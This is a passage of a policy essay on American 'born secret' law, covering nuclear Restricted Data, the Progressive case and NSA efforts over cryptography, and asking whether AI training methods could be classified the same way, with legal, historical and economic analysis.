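In 1960 several American companies asked to work on the gas centrifuge, which spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier atoms collect near the wall, leaving more of the lighter kind, uranium-235, near the centre. Repeating this many times produces fuel for a power station or, with further enrichment, for a bomb. Richard Hewlett, the Energy Department's historian, described the Atomic Energy Commission's dilemma in a study that the House Committee on Government Operations printed with its 1980 report. Private companies in Western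 Europe had done much of the recent research, so a ban would have put American firms at a disadvantage. But a cheap centrifuge plant, small and easy to hide, might help other countries get the bomb.

The commission offered companies access to its centrifuge data if they followed the security rules, handed over all the technical data they produced, and licensed their inventions to the government in return for royalties. Its staff then noticed that a company could avoid these terms by not asking for government data. From April 1961 the commission therefore applied the terms to all private centrifuge work, so even a company that used no government data had to share its results with the government and keep them from everyone else.

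The commission's lawyers spent most of the 1960s trying to write a general regulation for private Restricted Data. In 1965 an official at the Justice Department told them he was "not completely satisfied" that the Act covered such information. Lawyers in New York later pointed out that Congress had never discussed the question, because hardly any private nuclear research existed when it passed the two Acts. In January 1969 the commissioners again put off a decision, and they never issued the regulation.

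By then the commission's own contractors were far ahead of the private companies, so it saw less reason to let the companies continue. In the mid-to-late 1960s it asked the four that held permits to stop their research. All four did, and the commission never had to defend its authority in court. A lawsuit was probably unattractive because any company that hoped to sell nuclear equipment in America would have needed the commission's goodwill.

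KMS Industries, a company in Ann Arbor, Michigan, raised the same problem in late 1969. Its founder, Keeve "Kip" Siegel, and the physicist Keith Brueckner wanted to produce energy by firing lasers at tiny pellets of hydrogen fuel, crushing and heating them until their atoms fused. According to Mehlhorn (2024), in *From KMS Fusion to HB11 Energy and Xcimer Energy*, the Livermore weapons laboratory already had a classified laser fusion programme by 1963, and fusion pellets are similar enough to hydrogen bombs that research on one can reveal something about the other.

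The commission decided that KMS was producing Restricted Data and negotiated what officials called a no-fund contract, under which the company accepted a contractor's secrecy rules but received no government money. The company also had trouble over security clearances, a subject that the historian Alex Wellerstein raised with Brueckner in *Interview of Keith Brueckner* (2008). KMS kept working under these restrictions with its own money. A former Wall Street Journal reporter recalls in The New York Sun's *The Hottest Story Ever Told?* that the company promised a working reactor within five years and that its share price soared.

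KMS achieved fusion in 1974, but only on a tiny scale. Siegel died the next year, and the company came to depend on government contracts and never built a reactor. Scienceline, reporting a talk by Wellerstein, blames government secrecy, Cold War paranoia, intense rivalries and the limits of the technology. The technology was probably the largest obstacle. Livermore, with far more money and full access to classified research, did not get more energy out of a pellet than the laser put in until 2022, and nobody has yet built a commercial laser fusion reactor. Secrecy may still have made it harder for KMS to hire people, attract investors and learn from others' failures.

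### United States v. The Progressive

The government had once before stopped a magazine from printing information about the hydrogen bomb, without going to court. In March 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission asked Scientific American to cut several sentences from an article by the physicist Hans Bethe. The magazine agreed and destroyed the printing plates and 3,000 finished copies.

In 1978 the editors of The Progressive, a political monthly in Madison, Wisconsin, asked a freelance journalist, Howard Morland, to write about secrecy in the nuclear weapons programme. Morland had taken only a few science courses at university. He spent six months reading public documents, touring weapons factories and museums, and interviewing officials and scientists, and worked out how a hydrogen bomb uses an atomic explosion to set off a much larger fusion explosion. He had no access to classified documents,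 and the government never claimed that he had stolen any.

*Born Secret* (DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues, 1981) describes how the draft reached the government. The book is by four physicists at Argonne National Laboratory who reviewed the draft for the magazine and later helped with its defence. Another reviewer, a graduate student, gave his copy to George Rathjens, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Rathjens asked the editors not to print the article, and when they refused he sent it to the Department of Energy. The editors then sent the department their final version and asked it to check the article for accuracy.

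The department replied that parts of the article contained Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite it. The editors refused. On 9 March 1979 a federal court in Wisconsin temporarily barred publication, and on 26 March Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction.

The magazine's lawyers argued that everything in the article was already public or easy to deduce. They also argued that a law covering "all data" in a field was too broad and too vague for the First Amendment, because a citizen could not know which facts the government had released. The government answered that even if the individual facts were public, Morland had combined them in a way nobody had published, and that this combination was the secret. Warren agreed. He wrote that the article contained concepts "vital to the operation of the hydrogen bomb" that he could not find in public sources, and that it had taken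 skill to select and assemble the relevant information. He also found that the Act was neither vague nor overbroad.

The magazine appealed. In July the Supreme Court refused to speed up the appeal, saying that the magazine had lost any right to a quick hearing through its own delays. The appeals court heard the case on 13 September. By then a California computer programmer, Charles Hansen, had written a letter to three members of Congress and several newspapers that explained much the same design. On 15 September the government got an order stopping a student newspaper in Berkeley from printing the letter. The next day the Madison Press Connection, a newspaper that officials had not known about, printed it, which made the appeals court's decision unnecessary.

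On 17 September the government dropped both cases. Because the information was already public, the appeals court had nothing left to decide, and no higher court has ruled on whether the born-secret rule is constitutional. In a settlement a year later, Warren released about 95% of the sealed court papers, and the government agreed not to prosecute anyone. The magazine paid its own legal costs of about $250,000. The injunction had lasted almost six months, which DeVolpi and colleagues call the longest prior restraint in American history.

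Both sides claimed that the case had supported them. The Department of Energy told the House committee in June 1980 that it considered the born-secret rule as vital in an age of terrorism and spreading nuclear weapons as it had been after the war. It also said that it had "successfully" enforced the Act in two courts, and that only publication by someone outside the cases had defeated it. That is true in a limited sense, because the magazine and the student newspaper both obeyed the orders against them, and the Madison Press Connection was under no order. But an injunction binds only the people a court knows about, and the government had no way to find every copy of Hansen's letter in time.

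Sam Day, the magazine's managing editor, thought secrecy around the bomb did little to stop foreign governments and mainly kept Americans from debating it. DeVolpi and colleagues thought any competent team that looked for the technical ideas would find them. They also noted that the article gave none of the sizes, shapes or proportions a designer would need, so a country starting from it would still need a programme costing billions of dollars. But George Stanford, one of these colleagues, had warned Day that publication might encourage a country to begin research it would not otherwise have tried, though nobody has shown that this happened.

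### The attempt to control cryptography

While the Progressive case was in court, the National Security Agency was seeking similar control over cryptography, the science of codes. Governments had long done most of the work in the field, but in the 1970s university researchers and companies began doing original work too. The agency feared that foreign governments would learn to use codes it could not break, and that published research might reveal methods like those protecting American communications.

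The agency could already have secrecy orders placed on patent applications under the Invention Secrecy Act. In 1978 it did so for a cipher device by George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, and a device for scrambling radio conversations by Carl Nicolai and three other inventors. Both cases caused a public outcry. The agency's director, Vice Admiral Bobby Inman, conceded that the order on Davida was a mistake, because his material had already appeared in print. He defended the other order, on which his senior staff had disagreed, saying that the agency should err on the side of national security in uncertain cases. He also created a board of senior employees to approve any future orders. By 1980 the agency had only seven orders in force, six of them on inventions more than 40 years old.

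A patent order cannot stop researchers from publishing if they don't seek a patent, so the agency also tried to influence research funding. In 1977 two of its officials told the National Science Foundation, which pays for much American university research, that a presidential directive gave the agency control over cryptographic work. The foundation had already checked and found no such directive. One of the officials then said they would have to get a law passed. In August 1980 the foundation told Leonard Adleman, one of the inventors of the widely used RSA code, that it would not fund parts of his proposal. The next day Inman called and offered him agency funding. Adleman refused because he did not know what would happen if the agency wanted to classify his results.

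In 1978 Bobby Inman, director of the National Security Agency, gave the journal Science the first press interview by any head of the agency. Science reported that he would like authority similar to the Atomic Energy Commission's. Such authority for his agency would have made private research on codes secret in much the same way as private research on bombs. He did not get it, and the American Council on Education instead set up a group of academics and officials to consider a voluntary system in which researchers would send papers to the agency before publication.

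The House committee examined these efforts and found "no shred of evidence" that private ideas in cryptography were born classified. It found no law that gave the agency authority over university research, and said that attempts to restrict the field posed "enormous questions of constitutional validity". It welcomed the talks with academics but was uneasy that the group's public members had accepted the agency's warnings about unnamed threats without evidence. They had not even received a 1978 Justice Department opinion on whether export controls on cryptographic research were constitutional. The committee warned that if Congress waited, cryptography might become born secret through regulation or private agreement. It advised the foundation to reject any role for the agency in its cryptography grants. It withheld judgement on the Progressive case because the court papers had not arrived in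 time.

The group recommended voluntary review in 1981, over Davida's objection. The agency could ask an author to change or withhold a paper but could not require it. Some researchers took part, and there is little sign that the system held the field back. Strong encryption now protects ordinary phone calls, bank payments and websites.

Martin Hellman, a cryptographer at Stanford, had argued in 1980 that the country would benefit from this. He wrote that only poorer countries still used weak codes, and that they were improving them. The United States was the most computerised country in the world, so it had the most to lose if its communications were easy to read. His argument shows that secrecy in a widely useful technology can leave a country's own citizens less secure, but not that the agency lost nothing, since only the agency could know how much foreign traffic became unreadable.

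### What nuclear secrecy delayed

The clearest success of nuclear secrecy came before the Act existed. In 1940 American physicists found that graphite could slow neutrons well enough to run a reactor, and they withheld the paper. German scientists got the same measurement wrong and spent the war trying to obtain enough heavy water instead. Quist thinks the German programme might have gone quite differently if they had read the American result. A small group had hidden one finding for a few years from a rival that had no other way to notice its error.

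The halt in publication also gave the Soviet Union a clue. In 1942 a young Soviet physicist, G. N. Flyorov, noticed that leading nuclear physicists had stopped publishing in American and British journals. He concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin, urging him to start a Soviet project. The historian David Holloway tells this story in a paper that the House committee quotes. The Soviet Union then caught up much of the way through espionage. Its agents got detailed designs from inside the Manhattan Project, notably from the physicist Klaus Fuchs, who had passed his security checks. Historians commonly estimate that spying saved the Soviet programme a year or two. Most of this spying happened under wartime rules stricter than those that later applied to industry, so it is hard to blame on a lack of legal power.

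The hydrogen bomb is a better test of the Act itself, because its central idea dates from 1951. Five countries had tested one before Morland wrote his article:

| Country | First atomic test | First test of a full hydrogen bomb | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | 1952 | 7 years |
| Soviet Union | 1949 | 1955 | 6 years |
| Britain | 1952 | 1957 | 5 years |
| France | 1960 | 1968 | 8 years |
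| China | 1964 | 1967 | 3 years |

The gap mostly shrank, although the later countries knew that such a bomb was possible and had better computers. China took three years, which suggests that a determined state could find the idea quickly without American help. France, the exception, had excellent physicists but took longer than any other country, by most accounts partly because they struggled to find the right design. This weakens the claim by DeVolpi and colleagues that any well-qualified team would soon think of the design. Secrecy may have delayed France by a few years, but it did not stop any of the five countries.

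Secrecy over centrifuges failed for another reason. The commission could stop American companies but not European ones. In the 1970s A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer, took centrifuge designs from a Dutch contractor's workplace and used them in Pakistan's bomb programme.

The senators who wrote the 1946 Act said in their report that the secrets of the bomb were "matters of science and engineering that other nations can and will discover" and that the protection from secrecy would grow weaker "day by day". The 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons relied mainly on inspecting nuclear materials, which a country needs in quantity and cannot get just by learning how a bomb works. The secrecy rules stayed in force, and they probably still make a first bomb slower and more expensive to build for a weak state or a terrorist group.

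Secrecy also slowed the Americans. Szilard told senators in 1945 that splitting up information had kept American scientists from realising in 1940 that they could produce enough light uranium for a bomb. British scientists, who shared more freely among themselves, realised it and told Washington in 1941. Szilard thought the lost time had delayed the bomb until after the invasion of Europe. He had opposed the system and could not prove this, but others also saw the problem. The Manhattan Project took up a useful Navy method of enriching uranium only in 1944, although the Navy had been developing it before 1942. Szilard said the project did so only after scientists broke the rules and told each other about the method.

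### AI systems that produce weapon designs

The Act covers information no matter who produces it, so it may also cover what an AI model writes. In *AI “Born Secret”?*, a post for Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, Zhang and Henderson argue that a model that gives working instructions for a nuclear bomb may well be communicating Restricted Data, even if it has only combined public sources. Their main precedent is the Progressive case, in which the court treated a new combination of known facts as secret. They also cite John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton student who used public information to design an atomic bomb on paper in 1976.

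Zhang and Henderson distinguish between models by how the developer releases them. If a company runs a model on its own servers, it can filter dangerous answers, so perhaps only the answers would be secret. If a company publishes the weights, anyone can remove the safeguards, and they think the weights themselves might count as Restricted Data if people could extract weapon information from them. The government could then seek an injunction before the release, but an injunction would be of little use afterwards because nobody can recall published weights.

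Zhang and Henderson think there is a "high chance" that a developer would be liable, which seems too confident. Criminal liability requires intent to injure the United States or reason to believe that the information would injure it. They suggest that companies' own public warnings about nuclear risks could serve as evidence of either. But a company that warns of a danger and then tests for it, filters answers and bans offending users has a reasonable defence. Judge Warren's ruling does not bind other courts, and the case ended before an appeals court could rule on it. The 1998 regulations also require the secretary of energy or the deputy to decide personally that privately generated information is Restricted Data, which is hard to do for answers that a model produces in seconds for millions of users.

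The Act could also affect state law. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have held developers liable for mass casualties from weapons their models helped to create, but the governor vetoed it. Zhang and Henderson think a federal court might strike down the nuclear part of such a law because Congress has already reserved that area for federal regulation. They want the government to publish clear thresholds and a process for testing models, because large laboratories can talk to officials privately but smaller developers cannot.

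A developer testing whether its model gives dangerous answers about bomb design needs to know whether those answers are correct. The people who know hold security clearances and are not allowed to say. If a cleared expert confirmed that an answer was right, the company's staff might no longer be allowed to keep it.

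## Whether training methods could be made secret from birth

The born-secret rule may cover a bomb design that an AI model writes, but it does not cover the methods used to train the model. Congress would have to pass a new law to make those methods secret from birth. Arnold and Aschenbrenner want the strictest protection, but neither has drafted such a law.

The closest existing wording comes from treaty drafts with a different aim. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Aaron Scher and several colleagues, would have countries ban any research that might make AI systems cheaper to train or more capable. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that warns that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity. *Article VIII*, a similar draft on the website of a book by two of the institute's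 leaders, covers improvements to the methods used to create frontier models, training methods suited to consumer hardware, and even AI research outside machine learning. These drafts would stop the research everywhere, not reserve it for one country, but like a secrecy rule, they have to specify in advance which discoveries count.

An American law modelled on Restricted Data might define its subject as follows. The wording is only an illustration, and no official or author has proposed it:

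> "Restricted AI Data" means all data concerning (1) the design or training of frontier AI models, (2) the preparation of data to train such models, or (3) techniques that materially improve what such models can do or reduce the computing power they need, but does not include data that the Secretary of Commerce has declassified or removed from this category.

Another clause would have to define a frontier model, for example as one trained with more than 10^26 calculations, the threshold in the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule. Any method that met the definition would be born secret.

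### Seven hard cases

Google researchers published the transformer in June 2017. They had designed it for machine translation and trained the larger version with about 2.3 × 10^19 calculations, roughly one four-millionth of the threshold. If the law had been in force that spring, it would not have covered the most important method of the decade, because there were no frontier models for the method to improve. Congress could avoid this by defining frontier models as the most capable of their day. That definition would have covered the transformer, which beat the best translation systems, and a few years of secrecy might have been very valuable. But the idea was simple enough to leak in a conversation, and it built on work that researchers in Montreal had published in 2014. OpenAI used Google's published design for its first GPT model in 2018, so secrecy could also have held back an American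 company that later led the field.

A scaling law is a formula for how a model's errors fall as its developer adds computing power. In a simple version, the error is *L* = *aC*^(−*b*), where *C* is the computing power and *a* and *b* are constants that researchers find by experiment. In 2020 OpenAI researchers put *b* at about 0.05, which means ten times the computing power cuts the error by about 11%. The definition covers this formula because the formula concerns the training of frontier models. Keeping it secret might delay a rival, since it helps a company decide whether a much larger model is worth the money. But a competent rival could estimate the two constants by training a series of small models.

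The definition also covers recipes for cleaning training data, where secrecy could achieve more. A good recipe may contain hundreds of rules for removing duplicates, spam and badly written pages, which is too much to pass on in a conversation, and rivals cannot easily work it out from the finished model. But companies already guard such recipes as trade secrets. The definition would add a duty of secrecy for people who have never worked at a laboratory, such as a librarian who writes a program to remove duplicates from a web archive and learns that AI developers could use it.

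The third part of the definition is broad enough to cover prompting techniques. In 2022 researchers from the University of Tokyo and Google found that adding "Let's think step by step" to a question raised one model's score on a set of arithmetic problems from about 18% to 79%. Because this technique materially improves what a model can do, it would be Restricted AI Data for a frontier model. Making it secret would achieve nothing, since any customer might discover it by accident and the companies want their customers to know how to get good answers.

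According to Zhang and Henderson, a student who finds a better training method on her own would be in the position of John Aristotle Phillips, the Princeton student whose bomb design the government classified. She could make a useful discovery with modest equipment. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an estimate that researchers developed about half of the innovations in two well-known models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s, a common Nvidia chip. That is around 10^21 calculations, which eight H100s could do in about a day and a half at full speed. Scher knows of no way to find all the computers of that size. Officials would therefore probably learn of the student's method only when she published it, too late to keep it secret. If they learned of it earlier, they could forbid her to discuss it even with her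 supervisor.

The definition would still cover a method that a Chinese laboratory had already published, because "all data" has no exception for public information or foreign authors. An American engineer could break the law by explaining a publicly available paper to a colleague, while engineers in China discussed it freely. The secretary could release every such method, but somebody would have to keep track of them all, so a clause excluding published information would be simpler. An American company's private finding that the Chinese method works, or fails, on a much larger model could still be worth keeping secret.

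In the last case, an AI agent running experiments overnight finds a better method while the staff are asleep. The definition covers the method as soon as the agent saves its results. Secrecy could work unusually well here, because the method exists only on the company's servers and nobody has memorised it. However, somebody would have to recognise it among the night's results before a researcher without permission opened the file. Scher suggests that an AI system could check compliance with a treaty by screening a company's code and experiment logs for forbidden research, and a similar tool could label secrets. He warns that inspectors would need to confirm that the screening happened every time and that nobody could trick the system. The number of secrets might also grow very fast. If a laboratory's agents found 20 qualifying improvements a night, it would have 7,300 secrets after a year,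 more than the number of patent secrecy orders in force at the 1958 peak.

Secrecy would work best for the cleaning recipe and the agent's logs, which the company already has its own reasons to keep secret. A born-secret rule would add to trade secret law a duty on outsiders such as the librarian, the student and the customer, but officials could hardly enforce it against them.

### Where the nuclear comparison holds

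Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, a legal study of how the US government might restrict dangerous AI, treat the Atomic Energy Act as a ready precedent for classifying AI research. They compare chips to fissile material, and better algorithms to nuclear science. Six features of the two fields bear on whether a similar law would work:

| | Nuclear weapons | AI training methods |
|---|---|---|
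| Physical bottleneck | Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which few countries can make | Thousands of advanced chips for a frontier model, but only a few to develop many methods |
| Who owns the work | Mostly the government | Mostly private companies |
| Who knows the secrets | Cleared staff, most of whom see only part of a design | Perhaps tens of thousands of researchers, who often change employers |
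| Civilian use | Power stations and medicine, which do not need bomb designs | Nearly every product that uses a large model |
| How soon secrets go stale | Decades | Weeks to years |
| Boundary of the field | Particular materials and devices | Uncertain and moving |

The physical bottleneck is the most important of these. A thief with a bomb design still needs fissile material, and no improvement in design can reduce the amount to zero. A frontier model also needs scarce equipment, and Scher notes that only a handful of companies make the most advanced chips, so the comparison holds fairly well for a rival that wants to build the strongest models. But better methods keep reducing the number of chips needed, and nobody knows of a lower limit. Chips also have many ordinary uses, so a company can buy them openly without revealing what it plans to train. This weaker bottleneck makes secrecy about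 methods more attractive, but it also makes each leak more damaging.

Ownership is a clearer difference. A commentary in Mint points out that the US government started and ran the atomic bomb project, understood the science and controlled the technology afterwards. The Atomic Energy Act therefore mostly protected secrets the government already had. A similar law for AI would apply to discoveries that companies had paid for and officials might not understand. Private centrifuge research is a closer precedent, but those companies wanted access to government data, and AI laboratories do not depend on the government in that way.

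Scher's estimates of the number of relevant people range from thousands, counting only technical staff at the leading companies, to tens of millions, counting every software engineer and chip company employee. He considers tens of thousands reasonable. The government manages many more security clearances than that, so the researchers' nationalities and freedom to move are a bigger obstacle than their number.

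Defining which methods would be secret is a more serious problem. Congress could describe plutonium precisely, but "frontier AI" refers to whatever is best at the time. A note to *Article VIII* gives the example of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing system. It was among the most advanced AI systems in 2016 but does not fit neatly into today's division of methods into training, post-training and running a model. The treaty would let an international body revise the definition as the field changed. An American agency could do the same, but researchers would then have to keep checking whether their work had become secret.

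Supporters of the comparison with nuclear secrets have a stronger case on the value of information. In both fields, a short explanation, or even the news that something is possible, can save a rival months or years of work. AI companies even have an advantage over nuclear officials, because their secrets don't have to last as long. A company that hides a training method for a year may get most of the possible benefit, whereas bomb designs have to stay secret for generations.

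### Gibbons's critique of the Manhattan Project comparison

Rebecca Gibbons, a political scientist who studies nuclear weapons policy, thinks such comparisons are leading American policy in the wrong direction. Gibbons (2026) writes in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that the nuclear analogy has won out over dozens of others, citing the 2024 recommendation to Congress for a Manhattan Project-like programme and Energy Secretary Chris Wright's February 2025 description of the AI race as "Manhattan Project 2". She argues that analysts have paid too little attention to three parts of the analogy: who controls the technology, how to make it safe, and the idea of a Manhattan Project. In her view, a closer look shows that the government needs time and space to deal with the many threats from advanced AI.

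An American president can order a nuclear strike alone, and the head of a leading AI company can likewise decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. Gibbons thinks the comparison usefully draws attention to how much power one person can hold. But a nuclear strike kills directly, whereas an AI model causes harm later, when people misuse it. She quotes two other experts who argue that nuclear weapons have no equivalent to the public release of a powerful tool that anyone can use and improve.

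Her argument is a problem for proposals to make AI training methods secret from birth because it places much of the danger in the use of released models. A company could keep its training recipe perfectly secret and still release a model that helps criminals attack a power grid. Secrecy would protect an American lead, but it would do little to prevent that harm unless the main worry was that a hostile state would train a similar model without safeguards.

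People who use the analogy can reply that they mean something more modest. CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI* proposes bringing public and private talent together around AI infrastructure, as the original project unified atomic research. Wright has linked the analogy to building nuclear power stations for data centres. People can want the government to coordinate a large and urgent effort without thinking that a chatbot resembles a bomb. This is a good reply to the objection that AI is not a weapon, but it gives no reason for secrecy, because the United States could build power stations and data centres quickly while researchers published everything they found.

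Aschenbrenner's argument gives supporters of secrecy a stronger reply. He can accept that AI differs from a bomb in most ways and still hold that a hostile state would gain a great deal from a small amount of stolen information. Gibbons's point about company heads may even help him, since it gives the government a reason to have some say over the technology. But her concern is a better reason for public control over the release of models than for rules about who may know how they work. The two sides therefore disagree less about nuclear history than about whether the greater danger is a rival that catches up or a company that releases something harmful.

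### What the First Amendment would allow

A born-secret law would face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment as soon as the government tried to stop somebody from publishing a training method. A court would first ask whether the method counts as speech. Mark and Scher think that algorithms probably count and weights probably do not. People write, read and discuss training code, whereas weights are a list of a trillion numbers that determine what a machine does and mean almost nothing to a human reader.

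Legal arguments about such secrecy rely partly on two disputes from the 1990s, when the government required a licence to export strong encryption software and treated posting it on the internet as an export. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in California, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper explaining it. A federal court ruled in 1996 that his source code, the version of a program that people write and read, was speech. In 1999 a panel of three appeals judges agreed and struck down the licensing rules as a prior restraint. The appeals court withdrew that opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before they did, so the ruling is not binding. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his course website. In his case, another appeals court held in 2000 that the First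 Amendment protects source code, but that judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it.

If a training method is speech, an order not to publish it is a prior restraint. The Supreme Court struck down such an order in *Near v. Minnesota* in 1931, though it suggested that the government might stop a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troopships in wartime. In 1971 the Nixon administration tried to stop the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret Defense Department history of the Vietnam War. The Court ruled 6–3 for the newspapers because the government had not overcome the "heavy presumption" against prior restraints. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say that publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people.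 Mark and Scher expect a court to apply that test to AI research.

Most training methods would fail a test of direct and immediate harm. Suppose a researcher wants to publish a method that cuts the cost of a training run to a third. For the paper to harm Americans, a hostile state would have to read it, adapt the method, train a model for weeks or months, and then use the model against them. Each step may be likely, but the harm would be neither direct nor immediate. Mark and Scher add that the government could point to the destruction a nuclear weapon causes, whereas in September 2025 it had no comparable evidence for AI. A lawyer could now cite the hacking abilities that worried officials in June 2026, but those were abilities of finished models and would not show that publishing one training method was dangerous.

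A government lawyer could reply that Congress had not authorised an order against the newspapers in 1971, which mattered to some of the justices. A new AI law could let the government seek an injunction, as the Atomic Energy Act does, and the judge in the *Progressive* case treated that power as an important difference from the 1971 case. Zhang and Henderson also note that once the judge thought the magazine's article might injure the United States, he readily accepted that the magazine had reason to believe it could. If other judges followed him, the government would need little evidence about a researcher's state of mind.

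The lawyer could also argue that the law regulates what code does, not what it expresses. American courts have upheld limits on software for getting around copy protection. According to Mark and Scher, a court in Arizona refused to dismiss charges against an engineer who had exported nuclear simulation software, although he argued that code is speech. The lawyer's argument might support a ban on sending working training code abroad. It is much weaker for a ban on papers or lectures that explain an idea, since that would forbid speech because of its subject.

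*Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* is a better precedent for the government. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a law that stopped an American group from teaching banned terrorist organisations how to resolve conflicts peacefully. The government did not have to prove that an attack was imminent, and the Court gave weight to officials' predictions about national security. The government could use the case to defend a ban on helping a Chinese military laboratory train a model. But the case concerned help coordinated with particular foreign groups, and the Court left people free to speak independently. A student who posts a method online for everyone is closer to an independent speaker.

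The strongest answer is that many people who know valuable methods have already promised to keep them secret. In 1980 the Supreme Court ruled against Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer who had published a book without the review his contract required. He lost his profits even though the government did not claim the book contained classified information. A law requiring laboratory staff to sign similar agreements before working on certain methods would probably have a much better chance in court than one that bound everybody. Mark and Scher expect university research to receive the firmest protection and think commercial research may receive less.

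### Narrower forms of secrecy

Congress could replace "all data" with a short list of methods. Researchers would know what the law covered, and courts are generally more likely to uphold precise restrictions than broad ones. But a public list detailed enough for researchers to follow would reveal much of each method, and a secret list could bind only people whom officials had told about it. Officials would also have to keep the list up to date. According to Mark and Scher, ordinary rulemaking can involve up to 90 days of White House review, usually 30 to 60 days of public comment, and another 90 days of review. At the average pace of progress from 2012 to 2023, the computing power needed for a given result would halve during a single update. Exemptions for military and foreign affairs might shorten the process, and Mark and Scher think Congress should waive many of the remaining requirements.

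The law could instead cover only the results of very large experiments, such as unpublished findings from training experiments that use more than 10^24 calculations. Eight H100s running at full speed for a year would do about 2.5 × 10^23, so the student, the librarian and the customer with a clever prompt would all be outside the law. Companies that reached the threshold would know it. The law would miss many methods when they were first discovered, since researchers discover about half of them in small experiments. But Scher reports that many ideas that work in small experiments disappoint in large ones, and that the benefit of some of the most important innovations depends on scale. The results of large experiments, which show which ideas still work at scale, may therefore be the most worth keeping secret. Companies could still avoid the rule by splitting their experiments into smaller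 ones.

An expiry date on secrecy orders would suit AI training methods better than nuclear weapons. Suppose the chance that rivals have still not found a method halves every six months. The method would stay exclusive for about 8.7 months on average, and a one-year secrecy order would cover about 6.5 of those months, or three quarters of the possible benefit. The six-month figure is invented, but a time limit would be sensible for most methods. Officials could renew an order if they showed that the method was still valuable and unknown abroad. After the order ended, the company could still protect the method as a trade secret.

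Compensation would shift some of the cost of secrecy to the government. A company that had never intended to publish would lose little from a ban on publishing, but could lose a great deal if it couldn't use the method in products or share it with foreign staff. The Supreme Court has held that trade secrets can be property that the government must pay for if it takes them, though a company that could still use its own method would probably struggle to win such a claim. Owners of secret patents have rarely received much, so a new law would need a clearer formula. If the agency that requested an order had to pay for it out of its own budget, it would have a reason to request fewer.

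Congress could instead ask researchers to submit papers voluntarily to an agency for review before publication. Cryptographers accepted such a scheme in the 1980s, and Scher lists review before publication as a possible way of checking compliance with a treaty. Constitutional objections would be weak as long as researchers could ignore the agency's advice. They would be stronger if officials threatened those who refused. In a 2024 case brought by the National Rifle Association, the Supreme Court confirmed that officials may not use such pressure to suppress speech.

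The White House's voluntary scheme for testing models shows how such a review could lose researchers' trust. Officials do not plan to publish its details. A Semafor columnist thinks this secrecy does not inspire confidence, though he suspects the government does not yet have much of a method to hide. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* criticises the scheme for having no published criteria or defined timelines and little legal basis beyond government pressure. A review of research papers could avoid these faults with public standards, a short deadline and an independent appeal. It would still miss many of the most valuable methods, because leading companies seldom try to publish them.

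## What secrecy would cost science, safety work and public oversight

Supporters of secrecy mostly discuss what it would keep from rivals. Even if the courts upheld it, secrecy would also slow research in the United States by keeping researchers from talking freely to each other.

### How secrecy could lengthen or shorten a lead

A simple model combines the two effects. One year of progress is what the leading American company achieves in a year without special secrecy. Secrecy slows the company by a fraction *s*, to a speed of 1 − *s*. A rival can copy the company's methods after a lag of *d* years or do its own research and advance at a speed of *r*.

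If the rival copies, the lead settles at (1 − *s*) × *d* years of progress, where *s* is the fraction by which secrecy slows the company and *d* is the rival's lag in years. With no slowdown and a lag of half a year, the lead is 0.5. If strict secrecy slows the company by a quarter but raises the lag to a year and a half, the lead more than doubles, to 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.1.

Secrecy that works badly has the opposite effect. If the same slowdown raised the lag only from 0.5 to 0.6 years, the lead would shrink to 0.45. With a slowdown of a quarter, the lag has to rise above eight months before the company gains anything. The table gives the lead in years of progress, compared with 0.5 before secrecy:

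| Slowdown | New lag of 0.6 years | New lag of 1 year | New lag of 1.5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.54 | 0.90 | 1.35 |
| 25% | 0.45 | 0.75 | 1.13 |
| 50% | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

A rival that does its own research is more dangerous to a company that has slowed itself down. If *r* is above 0.75, the rival gains on the company every year and eventually overtakes it. A rival that starts half a year behind would catch up in five years at a speed of 0.85, or in two years at a speed of 1. If the company had kept its full speed, it would stay ahead in both cases.

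The company's own progress also suffers. After four years at three-quarters speed, it is a year behind where it would have been, so its customers have weaker models. People who think AI is advancing too fast to control might welcome the slowdown.

All these numbers, like Aschenbrenner's figure of 10%, are illustrative. There seems to be no published measurement of how much compartmentalisation slows an AI laboratory. The model also ignores differences in chips and treats *r* as fixed, although a rival's own research partly depends on what American scientists publish.

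The nearest measurements come from other fields. The economist Heidi Williams compared human genes sequenced first by the company Celera, which kept them under restrictive terms for up to two years, with genes sequenced first by the public genome project. Celera's genes led to roughly 20 to 30% less later research and product development. Daniel Gross, another economist, studied more than 11,000 patent applications that the US government kept secret during the Second World War. He found that the secrecy orders did hide the inventions, but that other inventors built on them less and later. Both studies are about outsiders who could not see a result, and neither measures how much a team slows down when its own colleagues may not share information with it.

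The Manhattan Project suggests that a laboratory can reduce this harm. At Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb, the director Robert Oppenheimer persuaded a reluctant army to let the scientific staff discuss the whole project at regular meetings inside the fenced site. An AI company could do the same, but then a single spy could learn everything, which compartments are meant to prevent.

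### The official case for open research

American officials had a similar debate about the Soviet Union in the early 1980s. In August 1982, objections from the Defense Department led engineers to withdraw scores of papers just before a conference in San Diego. A month later the National Academy of Sciences published *Scientific Communication and National Security*, from a panel led by Dale Corson, a physicist and former president of Cornell University.

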